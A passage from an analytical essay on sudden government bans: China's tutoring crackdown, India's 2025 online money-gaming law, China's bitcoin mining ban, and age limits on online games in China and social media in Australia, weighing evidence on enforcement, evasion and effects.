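Liu and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the policy increased tutoring. In late 2023 they surveyed 10,120 mothers online and asked them to recall their children's tutoring in each year since 2019. To measure how strictly each city enforced the policy, they counted official documents and news articles that mentioned measures such as inspections, undercover visits and blacklists. Families in stricter cities were 2 to 6.6 percentage points more likely to use tutoring than families in the least strict cities, and spent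 18% to 62% more on it. Most of the increase was in individual lessons. Liu and colleagues think the ban made parents anxious about their children's prospects, so they paid for whatever tutoring they could still get.

But comparing strict and lax cities cannot show whether tutoring rose or fell in the country as a whole. Suppose the ban cut spending by 40% in lax cities, from 100 to 60, but by only 25% in strict cities, from 100 to 75, because parents there panicked. Families in strict cities would then spend 25% more than families in lax ones (75/60 = 1.25), although both had cut back. Causation could also run the other way, since inspectors can find more violations and journalists have more to write about in a city with a lot of illegal tutoring. The strict and lax cities had similar trends before 2021, but illegal tutoring could still have surged in the strict cities afterwards and led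 to the articles.

Two other sources also suggest that tutoring fell overall, but not among better-off families. *The Impact of the "Double Reduction" Policy on the Participation and Expenditure* (Pang, Xue and Xiao, 2025) compared cities that piloted the policy with others. It found that families of low and middle social status cut their tutoring and spending, while the policy had no significant effect on high-status families. Caixin Global (2024) reported a household survey with the same pattern, in which rich families kept their tutors by paying for expensive underground lessons.

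Timing may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Ding and colleagues measured only the first year, when enforcement was at its height. Local officials later became less vigilant, according to Liu and colleagues, and in early 2024 the education ministry told them to be stricter.

Individual lessons are hard to police because they can take place in anyone's home. More than two years after the ban, the South China Morning Post reported that most surviving tutors worked underground and that parents needed connections to find one. *Purposes and Effects on English Language Learning Participants* (Baumber, 2025), which draws on 30 interviews, also describes a spreading black market. A year after the ban, average fees at legal institutions had fallen by 40%, but few of these institutions were left, and underground tutors charged more.

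Poorer families suffered most from this. Liu and colleagues found that the poorest quarter of families did not increase their tutoring in stricter cities, and that their children's class rankings fell. Parents in this group spent more time helping with schoolwork, and more mothers took jobs. Across all families, rankings did not change, but this is nearly automatic because a child can move up in a class only if another moves down. Rankings therefore don't show whether children learned more or less. The policy may have reduced poor children's stress while also hurting their chances of getting into good schools.

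The ban could not have reduced families' total education costs by much. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *The High Cost of Education in China* puts tutoring and other extracurricular activities at only 12% of households' education spending, compared with 73% for costs at school. Caixin Global (2026) cites a Duojing Education Research Institute finding that families' overall education spending had not fallen but had moved from tutoring centres to learning at home. Sales of learning tablets and similar devices doubled from 25.2 billion yuan in 2020 to 51.2 billion in 2023, though the pandemic probably contributed.

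### New Oriental and TAL after the ban

TAL's revenue fell by 76.8% in its first full financial year after it stopped teaching the banned subjects. Its main competitor, New Oriental, spent nearly 20 billion yuan on dismissing staff and cancelling leases, according to *The Chinese Double Reduction Policy*. Both companies had enough cash and name recognition to start again. New Oriental had former teachers sell farm produce by livestream, and expanded its classes in subjects the ban did not cover. TAL began selling learning tablets. In the year to May 2024, New Oriental's revenue was about $4.3 billion, back to its level before the ban.

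The exemption for older pupils also helped. In March 2025 more than 6,000 institutions, over 2,000 of them for-profit, were still tutoring pupils in the last three years of school. The government has softened its tone without repealing the ban. In August 2024, with consumer spending weak, the State Council included education and training among the services it wanted people to spend more on.

### What India banned

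Indian law traditionally treated games of skill more leniently than games of chance. Companies such as Dream11, where players pick fantasy cricket teams, and Junglee Games, which offers the card game rummy, built a large industry on the claim that their games required skill. *The Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025* (India Code, 2025) abolished the distinction with a ban that applies "irrespective of whether such game is based on skill, chance, or both".

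Anyone who offers such games faces up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 10 million rupees (about $115,000 at the time). Police can make arrests without a warrant. The law also punishes banks that process payments for the games and people who advertise them, and it lets the government block websites. It sets no penalty for playing. Banks and payment companies are a chokepoint because a site cannot operate without taking deposits, wherever its servers are.

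India's lower house approved the bill on 20 August 2025 and the upper house a day later, without debate, as The Hitavada's *Parlt passes bill to ban online money games* reported. The president assented on 22 August.

The government blamed the games for addiction, lost savings, suicides, fraud and money laundering. The Press Information Bureau's *Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Bill, 2025* (2025) quotes the minister responsible, Ashwini Vaishnaw, citing an estimate that the games had harmed 450 million people, who had lost more than 200 billion rupees. He did not say where the estimate came from. If it is right, the average loss was about 440 rupees, or $5, so serious harm must have fallen on a much smaller number of people who lost far more, and 450 million looks more like a count of players than of victims. Other evidence of harm comes from the University of Exeter's *"Exploitative"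 online money gaming in India causing financial, health and social harm*, which describes the big companies as spending heavily to hook users and then profiting from addictive design.

India's whole online gaming industry was worth 330 billion rupees (about $4 billion) in 2023, according to MyGov's *Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Bill 2025*, a government blog. Vaishnaw said the law would promote two-thirds of the sector. The government divides online games into e-sports, social games and money games, so he may have meant two of the three kinds of game rather than two-thirds of revenue.

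### A shutdown before the law was in force

The big companies closed their money games within days, although the law did not take effect until 1 May 2026. Junglee's owner, the betting group Flutter, stopped its real-money games on 22 August 2025, the day the president signed the law (Walsh 2026, *India Supreme Court Rejects Junglee Review Pleas On Gaming Bans*). In November the companies told the Supreme Court that their operations had been at a standstill for over a month (LatestLY). In January the government had still not brought the law into force (Storyboard18, *Five months on, PROGA remains unnotified*).

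On paper, the notice period was more than eight months, but the companies did not use it, because a notice period only gives companies time to adjust if they know when it will end. The government could have set any starting date, and managers risked prison if they were still operating on that day. Banks had similar reasons to cut the companies off early.

Flutter had expected about $200 million in revenue from Junglee in 2025 and employed more than 1,100 people there. Dream11's co-founder, Harsh Jain, said the ban had wiped out 95% of his group's revenue. Before the law passed, industry associations warned that it would destroy 200,000 jobs and drive players to illegal offshore sites. These claims came from companies trying to stop the bill and are much less reliable than Flutter's count of its own employees.

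Telangana Today reported a potential loss of 200 billion rupees in tax revenue, a figure the industry had also used. That figure can hardly be right if the government is also right that players lost 200 billion rupees a year. Gaming companies' earnings and the tax they pay both come out of players' losses, so 200 billion in tax would leave nothing for the companies.

Some players could have moved offshore, because illegal sites were plentiful before the ban. The government blocked 1,524 betting and gambling sites and apps between 2022 and June 2025. In August 2026, SahilOnline's *SC to hear pleas challenging new online gaming law* (2026) reported that a campaign group, the Centre for Accountability and Systemic Change, had given the Supreme Court a list of 2,000 apps that it said still offered betting, some of them disguised as social games or e-sports. The group wants stricter enforcement,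 so its bias is opposite to the industry's, but both say that illegal betting continues. The list does not show how many people use the apps or how many of those users once played on Dream11, so the total amount of gambling may have fallen a lot or very little.

### What the courts did

Gaming companies challenged the Act in three regional high courts. In September 2025 the Supreme Court took over all the cases, according to the Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act, 2025*. The companies argue that a total ban is disproportionate, that it violates their right to trade, and that only India's states may legislate on gambling. In August 2026 the Court agreed to hold a final hearing and told the parties to complete their written arguments. The case is pending, and the ban remains in force.

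The Court has meanwhile decided two related cases, mostly against the industry. On 27 May 2026 it upheld bans by the states of Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, ruling that playing a game for money is gambling however much skill it takes and that nobody has a fundamental right to run such a game. In October it refused to reconsider. The ruling badly weakens the companies' argument about the right to trade, but it could strengthen their argument about the states. Shrivastava (2026) explains in *Why Supreme Court Held State Laws Banning Online Gaming Are Traceable To* that the Court based the states' power on their responsibility for public order, which it said could include social and economic disturbances. The companies can now ask why the national parliament should have the same power.

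In the other case, the Court upheld a 28% tax on online gaming and let the government collect it for past years, which exposed companies to demands of more than 1.5 trillion rupees, according to webindia123's *Online gaming firms move Supreme Court seeking review of verdict* (2026). That is over four times the size of the whole industry in 2023. But the Court also said officials should tax deposits. *India Cuts GST Demands on Dream11, Gameskraft and Games24x7 by 75%* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that officials then recalculated three of the largest demands and cut them by three-quarters.

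The method matters because players bet the same money repeatedly. If a player deposits 100 rupees and keeps betting the winnings until their bets total 400 rupees, a 28% tax on every bet comes to 112 rupees, more than the deposit. The same tax on the deposit alone is 28 rupees.

The companies can still offer free games, social games and e-sports, but the rules for these are unsettled. iGB's *Does the PROG Act & Rules 2026 deliver a clear reset* (2026) lists open questions about what counts as a game, which businesses must comply, and how they may take payments. A new regulator, the Online Gaming Authority of India, is supposed to settle these questions.

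### Demand, harm and the role of courts

Both governments closed large companies quickly, but the demand for tutoring was probably harder to suppress than the demand for money games. Parents buy tutoring largely because other parents do. If the ban had stopped all tutoring, no child would have fallen behind for lack of it, but once some families evaded the ban, others had reason to follow. Gamblers do not face this pressure to keep up, and companies stimulate much of the demand for gambling through advertising. India's ban on advertisements may therefore reduce gambling even if determined players can still find a site. However, the players most likely to look for one are those already addicted, whom the law was most meant to protect.

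This also makes it hard to judge success. China's pupils seem to have had an easier first year, and at least the less wealthy families spent less on tutoring. But inequality, which the policy was meant to reduce, probably grew. In India, the closures show that the companies obeyed. To know whether addiction and debt have fallen, researchers would have to follow former players, including those who now bet illegally and have little reason to admit it.

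India's experience also suggests that democracies, like authoritarian states, can crack down suddenly. Its parliament passed a ban on a multibillion-dollar industry in two days, and more than a year later the courts have not let the industry reopen. The courts' clearest effect since the ban has been on the size of the companies' tax bills. Even if the companies win their case, they will have lost staff, players and investors by then.

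India's real-money gaming companies had more influence before the national ban. Tamil Nadu and Karnataka banned these games in 2021, when the industry was smaller, but their high courts struck the bans down. The companies then grew for several more years, and the national parliament had shut them down by the time the Supreme Court ruled that the high courts were wrong.

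## China's ban on bitcoin mining

When China banned bitcoin mining in 2021, it had almost half of the world's capacity. Much of that capacity moved abroad, and some kept operating in secret. Miners could move because, unlike tutoring companies in China and gaming companies in India, they didn't depend on customers at home, and their main asset was a machine that fits in a shipping container.

Miners, rather than a central bank, record bitcoin payments. They use computers to add batches of transactions, called blocks, to a shared ledger. They compete to guess a number that meets certain conditions, and the winner adds the next block and receives new bitcoins plus users' fees. The number of guesses per second is called the hash rate. *Revisiting Bitcoin's carbon footprint* (de Vries, Gallersdörfer and colleagues, 2022) estimates that in May 2021 about 2.9 million specialised machines made 160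 quintillion guesses a second, or 160 exahashes per second (EH/s), and used 13 gigawatts (GW) of electricity. The software makes guessing harder when computing power grows and easier when it shrinks, so that a block appears every ten minutes on average. The total reward in bitcoins therefore stays about the same however many machines compete for it, and miners share it roughly in proportion to their computing power.

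### The orders of 2021

Some Chinese local governments had attracted miners with cheap electricity and tax breaks, and many miners called their operations data centres. In March 2021 Inner Mongolia, which depends on coal, became the first region to ban mining on environmental grounds. In May a State Council committee responsible for financial stability called for a crackdown on bitcoin mining and trading. Xinjiang, Sichuan and other provinces issued their own bans in May and June, and in parts of Sichuan officials told miners to clear out their servers. Most miners had a few weeks' notice at best.

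The detailed national rules came only in September, after the largest mines had closed. Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021) summarises a notice from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body. The notice prohibited new mining projects, barred power companies from supplying miners, and made the ban on new projects a criterion for judging local governments' energy performance. Existing projects were to wind down in an orderly way while paying a surcharge of at least 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Sichuan set its surcharge at 2 yuan, about three times the normal commercial price of electricity.

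The planning body wanted to save energy and cut carbon emissions. On the same day, the central bank published a notice against cryptocurrency trading, which it blamed for money laundering and disorder in the financial system, according to the government's website, gov.cn. China Daily reported that in November the planning body told local governments to pay particular attention to state-owned organisations that were mining. Courts also stopped enforcing mining contracts. A Beijing court voided a contract that two companies had signed in June 2020, almost a year before the crackdown.

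### A reported share of zero

The best data on where mining takes place come from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance at the University of Cambridge. Most miners belong to pools, which combine their members' computing power and share out the rewards. Four pools gave the centre data on their members' locations, based on internet addresses. The figures below come from *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022).

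| Share of global hash rate | China | United States | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | 4.1% | 1.4% |
| April 2021 | 46% | 16.8% | 8.2% |
| August 2021 | 0% | 35.4% | 18.1% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | 37.8% | 13.2% |

China's share of bitcoin mining had fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban, so simply comparing 2019 with 2022 would exaggerate the ban's effect. China's reported share was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 22.3%, or 30.5 EH/s, in September.

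Miners could hardly have built so much hidden capacity in a month. Cambridge's preferred explanation is that many had never left China, but had used virtual private networks or other proxies to appear to be abroad. When the initial danger passed, they switched to proxies inside China, which are faster and so lose them less revenue. Cambridge's figures support this explanation. They imply that the whole network grew by about 16 EH/s between August and September, only about half of China's supposed gain, so recorded mining in the rest of the world must have fallen by about 14 EH/s, as one would expect if miners whom the data had placed abroad reappeared in China.

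The network's total hash rate is a useful check because it includes miners with false addresses, and anyone can estimate it from the difficulty of the guessing and the speed at which blocks appear. De Vries and colleagues note that, according to the pools' data, 44% of mining was in China just before the crackdown, and that the total hash rate had fallen by 45% by early July. If both figures are right, nearly all Chinese mining stopped for a short time, and the secret mining grew over the summer.

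But the pools covered less than half of the network, and their members may not have been typical. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that China had about 75% of bitcoin mining before the ban, and finds that total bitcoin mining fell by 51% from peak to trough. On those numbers, about a third of Chinese mining never stopped. Cambridge's 46% is the better figure for spring 2021, since its data show 75% only in 2019. But the extent of the shutdown remains uncertain, as Alexander Neumueller, who led the Cambridge project, acknowledged in The Block's *New data confirm that many Bitcoin miners kept operating in China*.

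The ban damaged the industry and also made it harder to measure, because it gave miners a reason to lie about where they were. As of late 2024, Cambridge's map had no data after January 2022. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (Ibañez, Ladda and colleagues, 2024) simply assumed that China's share after that date was 15%.

### Why the machines moved

Because the total reward is fixed, a ban in one country makes mining more profitable everywhere else. Suppose that 100 identical machines share a reward of $1,000 an hour. Each earns $10. Each also costs $10 an hour to run, including electricity, rent and wear, so nobody has a reason to add another machine. A ban then shuts down 45 of them. At first blocks appear more slowly and the other 55 machines earn no more than before. But once the software has made the guessing easier, each of them earns

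$1,000 ÷ 55 = $18.18 an hour.

That is a profit of $8.18, so the owners of the idle machines want to ship them abroad and other investors want to buy new ones. They keep adding machines until there are 100 again and each earns $10.

All else equal, a ban permanently reduces mining only to the extent that it pushes miners to more expensive places. If running a machine abroad costs $12.50 an hour, miners stop adding machines at 80, when the $1,000 hourly reward just covers their costs. A rise in the price of bitcoin can erase this reduction. If bitcoin is worth 50% more, the reward is $1,500 an hour, which covers 120 machines at the higher cost.

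The real network recovered quickly. Its hash rate fell to 57 EH/s on 27 June 2021 but was back to 194 EH/s, almost its level before the ban, on 21 December. It reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022. Ibañez and colleagues note that mining machines are easy to move, need few workers and can run without a grid connection. So many machines were sitting idle that mining could resume without building new ones.

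Anyone who kept mining secretly in China also earned more, and each hidden machine's earnings rose as the police closed more of the other mines. Underground tutors similarly charged more after the legal tutoring companies closed.

The United States gained the most, though its mining was already growing before the ban. American mining grew from 15.7 to 26.2 EH/s between January and June 2021, before many Chinese machines could have arrived, and then to 71 EH/s by January 2022. Cheap electricity, available buildings and favourable state laws probably all helped.

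Miners who moved to Kazakhstan found less stable conditions. Power shortages followed their arrival, and the government raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered mines. In January 2022, a shutdown of the country's internet during political unrest immediately cut bitcoin's global hash rate by 15%. Longer notice from China might have given more miners time to find places with spare electricity, though they would still have left China.

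### Dirtier electricity

De Vries and colleagues estimate that the carbon intensity of the electricity used for bitcoin mining rose by 17% after the ban, from an average of 478 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2020 to 558 in August 2021. The renewable share of that electricity fell from 41.6% to 25.1%.

The main reason was that miners lost access to Chinese hydropower. Before the ban, many of them moved their machines every year to Sichuan for the rainy season, when its dams produce cheap electricity, and back to coal regions such as Xinjiang for the dry season. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15% to 61%. After the ban, miners used more American natural gas and more coal from Kazakhstan, whose power stations are less efficient than China's.

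Neumueller (2022), in *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact*, finds a smaller increase of 8%, from 491 grams in 2020 to 532 in 2021. His 2021 figure includes the months before the ban, whereas de Vries and colleagues looked only at August, when the Cambridge data showed no mining in China. If hidden miners were using Sichuan's hydropower that month, de Vries and colleagues' estimate of 17% is too high. However, the data also placed some miners in Germany and Ireland, which have fairly clean electricity but where Cambridge's researchers know of no significant mining. Moving those miners elsewhere in the calculation raises the August figure by another 3%. By January 2022, Neumueller's estimate had fallen to 507 grams, 3% above the 2020 average.

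Total emissions depend on how much electricity miners use and how clean it is. Emissions must have dropped for some weeks in the summer of 2021, while the machines were off. In September 2022 the annual rate of emissions was 14% below the 2021 total, but Neumueller attributes this to low profits, which led miners to retire inefficient machines. The ban's lasting effect on total emissions was probably small compared with the effects of bitcoin's price and better hardware.

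The effect also depends on which mines close. Ibañez and colleagues modelled bans in different places, assuming that displaced miners would spread across the rest of the world in proportion to existing mining. In their model, removing the mining that remained in China in 2024 would cut global emissions by 2.1 million tonnes a year. A ban in Xinjiang alone would cut them by 3.1 million tonnes, while one in Sichuan would raise them by 1.7 million. A ban limited to the coal regions would therefore have been better for the climate than the national one. Inner Mongolia's order in March 2021 was closer to that approach, but the hydropower provinces had bans too within three months.

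### Fewer and larger miners

Bitcoin's security depends on nobody controlling most of the hash rate, since whoever did could block or reverse payments. Ju and colleagues used difference-in-differences to test whether the ban concentrated bitcoin mining among fewer miners, comparing it with Ethereum, which was also mined at the time. Ethereum miners mostly used graphics cards, which they could resell or put to other uses, whereas bitcoin machines can only mine. They expected the specialised machines to make recovery harder, because only large companies could afford to ship them abroad and wait for a new site.

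They measured how evenly miners shared the production of blocks, using a statistic called Shannon entropy. A network with an entropy of H bits is as decentralised as one with 2^H equal miners. Bitcoin started at about 3.7 bits, and the ban reduced this by 0.21 bits relative to Ethereum, which is like going from

2^3.7 ≈ 13 equal miners to 2^3.49 ≈ 11.

Bitcoin took more than six months to recover. The loss was real but modest, and nowhere near enough to give one miner control.

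The reason for the loss is less certain. China's ban also covered Ethereum, whose hash rate fell by 26%, about half as much as bitcoin's. Ju and colleagues tried to adjust for this difference, but with only two cryptocurrencies and one exposure figure for each, they could not separate the effect of specialised machines from the effect of a bigger shock. Bitcoin may have become more concentrated simply because it lost more miners.

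The ban made bitcoin mining less geographically concentrated. China had 46% of mining in April 2021, and no country has had as large a share in the estimates since.

### The return of Chinese mining

Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reported in November 2025 that China had 14% of the world's hash rate, the third-largest share. The figure came from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, which sells products to miners. Another data company, CryptoQuant, put the share at 15% to 20%. Sales of mining machines also suggest a rebound. Canaan, the world's second-largest manufacturer, made 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024.

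Miners told Reuters they had returned for cheap electricity, especially in Xinjiang, which generates more than it can send to the rest of the country. Some indebted local governments had also built too many data centres and were left with spare computing capacity. Local officials had welcomed miners before 2021 for similar reasons, and the ban did not remove those incentives.

A month after the Reuters report, the authorities closed mines in Xinjiang. Jack Kong, who runs the chip company Nano Labs, said that the network had lost about 100 EH/s and that at least 400,000 machines were off. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) reports similar figures from others in the industry. *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (TheEnergyMag, 2025) uses data from mining pools and puts the loss at only about 20 EH/s. The lower figure fits better with *Global Hashrate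 Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), which estimates that China's hash rate fell from 145 to 125 EH/s between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. More machines may have shut down at first, with some soon restarting.

On 6 February 2026, eight Chinese government departments issued a notice that took effect immediately, according to Conventus Law's *China*. Reed Smith's *China's new regulatory framework on RWA tokenisation* reports that mining remains prohibited and that existing projects must end. China's planning body had made the same demand in 2021.

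Canaan had told Reuters that making and selling mining machines was still legal in China, but Fakti.bg's *China confirms ban on cryptocurrency transactions and mining* reports that the new notice prohibits both. Machine makers could be a better chokepoint than power companies, much as chip makers might be for AI, because inspectors can find a factory more easily than a few machines beside a remote dam. Controls on new sales would not affect the machines miners already own.

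By the third quarter of 2026, China's hash rate had fallen to 115 EH/s, or 12.2% of the total, behind the United States with 36.7% and Russia with 17.2%. Philpot attributes the decline partly to enforcement in Xinjiang. This is plausible for the full year, when Chinese mining shrank by 8% while American mining grew by 7%. It explains the latest quarter less well, because China's hash rate fell by 4% while the whole network's fell by 6.3%. Bitcoin's price had halved since October 2025, and many American miners were turning their sites into AI data centres.

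### Energy and financial risk inside China

The ban did save electricity in China. Before it, Chinese miners made up 46% of a network drawing 13 GW, so they used about 6 GW, less than 1% of the country's electricity use. China's hash rate is now higher than it was then, at 115 EH/s compared with roughly 74, but new machines use far less power per guess. Harper's figures for the Xinjiang closures imply that the machines there used about a sixth as much power per guess as the 2021 average. If all Chinese miners had machines that efficient, they would use around 1.5 GW today, though secret miners may well have older ones.

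Better hardware explains much of that fall. The ban's effect is the difference between China's current share of the network and the share it would otherwise have had. With 46% of today's network, China would have about 430 EH/s, almost four times its actual level. Its share was already falling before 2021, so the true gap is probably smaller. The savings are also worth less than they appear in places like Xinjiang, where some of the electricity miners use would otherwise go to waste.

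The effect on financial risk is harder to judge. The ban could not reduce the supply of bitcoins, because the network creates the same number wherever the miners are, and speculators in China could buy coins mined abroad. The separate ban on trading was the main measure against speculation. The mining rules did require banks to stop lending to miners and recover existing loans, which should have reduced the banks' exposure to a volatile industry. The risks probably grew for people still involved in mining, who can lose their machines in a raid and are unlikely to recover lost profits in court if a business partner cheats them.

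## Age limits on online games in China and social media in Australia

China and Australia have each restricted children's use of a popular product while leaving it legal for adults. In September 2021 China cut the time that under-18s may spend on online games to three hours in a normal week. In December 2025 Australia became the first country to bar under-16s from holding social media accounts. Bitcoin miners could respond to a ban by shipping their machines abroad, but games companies and social networks want to keep their adult customers, so they have to work out which users are children.

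### Who has to check

China's 2021 limit on online games tightened an older one. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) describe a November 2019 rule that allowed under-18s to play for an hour and a half a day, or three hours on public holidays, and banned play between 10 pm and 8 am. That came to 10.5 hours in an ordinary week. The 2021 rule allowed play only from 8 to 9 pm on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. The government announced it on 30 August, and it took effect two days later.

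Large companies could comply that quickly because they already had to register players under their real names. A player gives a name and national identity number, the company checks them against a government system, and the game logs minors out when their time is up. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rules on minors up to ten times its illegal income, and in serious cases can shut it down. They also have less formal leverage, because companies need a licence to sell a game in China.

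Australia's law also puts the duty on companies. Parliament passed it on 29 November 2024, and it took effect on 10 December 2025, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s from having accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million (US$35 million). Children and parents face no penalty. A child may still watch YouTube without logging in, because the law restricts accounts rather than viewing. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers that the law covers ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube.

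The law does not specify how platforms should establish a user's age. They can ask for an identity document, estimate age from a selfie, or look for clues in what the user posts, but the regulator has told them that a self-declared age is not enough. If a case goes to court, judges will decide what was reasonable. Companies had a year's notice of the law but less than three months' notice of how the regulator would interpret it, because the regulator published its formal guidance only on 16 September 2025.

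### Playing time in China

Zendle and colleagues tested whether the 2019 rule reduced heavy gaming. They used records from Unity, an American company whose software many developers use to build games and track how long people play them. The data cover 7 billion hours of play in China across more than a million games, from 11 weeks before the rule to 11 weeks after it. The data include 2.4 billion player profiles, but one person can have many. The researchers classified a profile as a heavy gamer's in any week with more than four hours of play a day on six days.

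The share of profiles playing heavily rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. As a ratio of odds, this is

(0.0088 ÷ 0.9912) ÷ (0.0077 ÷ 0.9923) ≈ 1.14.

Zendle and colleagues decided in advance that a change smaller than a factor of two would have no practical importance. Heavy play rose more in Belgium, Poland and Russia than in China over the same weeks, so they do not think the rule backfired. A separate analysis of 10,000 individual players found no fall either. During peer review they added a check on the September 2021 rule, which found that heavy play had again risen, from 0.44% to 0.59%. They think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective.

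The study says less about children than this suggests. Unity's data do not include ages, and most players are adults. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time people in China spent on its games in September 2020. Suppose minors also made up 6.4% of the heavy players in Unity's data, and the rule stopped every one of them from playing heavily. The share of profiles playing heavily would have fallen from 0.77% to

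0.77% × (1 − 0.064) = 0.72%.

Ordinary swings from week to week were much larger than that. The rule could have halved heavy play only if about half of all heavy players were minors and it stopped every one of them. Children may well be more common in the small mobile games that Unity mostly covers than in Tencent's, but they probably don't make up half of the heavy players. The study is good evidence that China's rules did not transform gaming as a whole, but it cannot rule out a large fall in play among minors.

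Tencent reported that minors' share of playing time on its games in China fell to 0.7% in September 2021, the first month of the three-hour limit. In November 2022 China's main games industry association, which has close ties to the state, announced that more than 75% of young players spent less than three hours a week on games and that addiction was "basically solved". By that figure, up to a quarter of young players still used their full legal allowance or exceeded it.

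Tencent's figures and Zendle's can both be right, because they cover different people and different games. Tencent counts players registered as minors. A child who borrows an adult's account drops out of that count even if he plays as much as before. If he moves to a game whose developer never checks ages, he also drops out of Tencent's figures and may appear in Unity's. Zendle and colleagues think that tens of thousands of small developers may be unable to verify ages properly, and that the authorities may be unable to police them all. They found no surge in new installations after the 2019 rule, but a child can borrow an account without a new installation.

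Tencent had also begun asking some people who played late at night on adults' accounts to scan their faces, which partly closed this loophole. The 2021 rule therefore probably reduced gaming by minors, though by less than the nearly 90% drop in Tencent's figures.

### Licences, small studios and a withdrawn draft

Losing young players cost the big companies little. Minors' share of Tencent's games revenue in China fell from 4.8% in September 2020 to 1.1% a year later. The licensing system did more damage, because regulators approved no new games from the end of July 2021 until April 2022. They had imposed a similar freeze in 2018. They did not announce this one or say when it would end, so studios could not plan around it.

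A freeze on licences hurts small companies most. Tencent could still earn money from its older hits and from games it sold abroad, while a studio with one unfinished game had nothing to sell in China. *Securities Daily*, a state-run newspaper, reported at the end of 2021 that about 14,000 games-related companies had cancelled their registration since the freeze began. The count includes advertising and merchandise businesses as well as studios. About 18,000 such companies had closed in the whole of 2020, when there was no freeze. At that rate about 7,500 would have closed in five months anyway, roughly half of the 14,000, but many articles repeated the full figure as a measure of the damage.

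Game sales in China fell about 10% in 2022, to 266 billion yuan, then recovered to a record 303 billion in 2023. The shortage of new games probably contributed to the fall, as did weak consumer spending and the end of the lockdown boom.

On 22 December 2023 the regulator published draft rules that would have affected adults too. They would have banned rewards for logging in every day or for spending money for the first time, and required games to cap players' spending. Tencent's shares fell by 12% in Hong Kong that day, and those of its main rival, NetEase, fell by about 25%. At one point the two companies had lost around $80 billion in value. The regulator quickly promised to revise the draft and approved 105 new games three days later. In January the draft disappeared from its website.

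This procedure was formally much gentler than the two days' notice of 2021, because the regulator had published a draft and given the public a month to comment. Investors sold anyway, partly because the rules threatened the way games make money, but probably also because they had learned from the campaign against the internet platforms to expect the worst. A consultation calms markets only if investors believe that comments can change the result. Withdrawing the draft may have made the regulator's next consultation more credible, but it may also have shown companies that a big enough fall in share prices can stop a rule.

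### Closed accounts in Australia

Platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million under-16 accounts in Australia by mid-December 2025. eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* announced the figure, and the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, said she was "very pleased". By March 2026 she was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube for possible breaches.

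The number of closed accounts is a poor measure of how many children lost access. *Evaluation of the Social Media Minimum Age on Australian Young People*, a plan for a study of the law, estimates that the law would affect about 1.2 million young people, which works out at nearly four closed accounts each. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) explains that many children had several accounts and that some closed accounts were not in use. Later totals have the same problem. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had removed more than 750,000 accounts by August 2026 and 1,536,000 by December, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). The increase could reflect better detection, or the same children opening new accounts and losing them again.

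Surveys are more informative. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again in March and April 2026.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
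| Played online games daily | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Agreed that "most kids my age use social media" | 85.1% | 74.0% |

Around 70% of the children who had an account before the law still had one afterwards. Parents in an earlier survey had reported a bigger drop in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%, but they probably overestimated it. Among children using social media, the proportion whose parents did not know rose from 23.3% to 33.3% after the law took effect. Some children may have hidden their accounts, and some parents may have assumed that the law had worked.

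Most children who kept an account did not need a workaround. Half said that a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had an account that listed their age as 16 or over. Only 7% had used a virtual private network, and 11% had help from a parent. eSafety found that some platforms invited children who had already given an age under 16 to take an age test, or let them repeat the test until they passed, which made the check easy to beat. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a commercial survey with similar findings, in which 31% of children had ever had a face scan and nearly half of those had passed as 16 or older.

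The penalties help explain why companies did not try harder. Meta's revenue was about $164 billion in 2024, so Australia's maximum fine for a breach equalled roughly two hours of its sales. Chinese regulators, by contrast, can keep a company's next game off the market. In June 2026 the Australian government proposed doubling the maximum to A$99 million and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*. The regulator had hoped to decide by the middle of the year whether to act against any of the five platforms. In October the communications minister said the regulator was using new powers to prepare a case, but the regulator had not yet filed it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Social media ban*.

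Meta argues that phone operating systems or app stores should check ages and pass the result to every app. Meta has an obvious interest in this, because it would move the work from Meta to Apple and Google. Apple and Google are also a chokepoint, since their systems run on nearly every phone. But the checks would not cover a child who uses a parent's phone or watches videos without an account.

Reddit, one of the ten platforms, has asked Australia's highest court to strike down the law. In November 2026 a government lawyer told the court that the law was a modest and justified curb on political expression.

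### Did teenagers use social media less?

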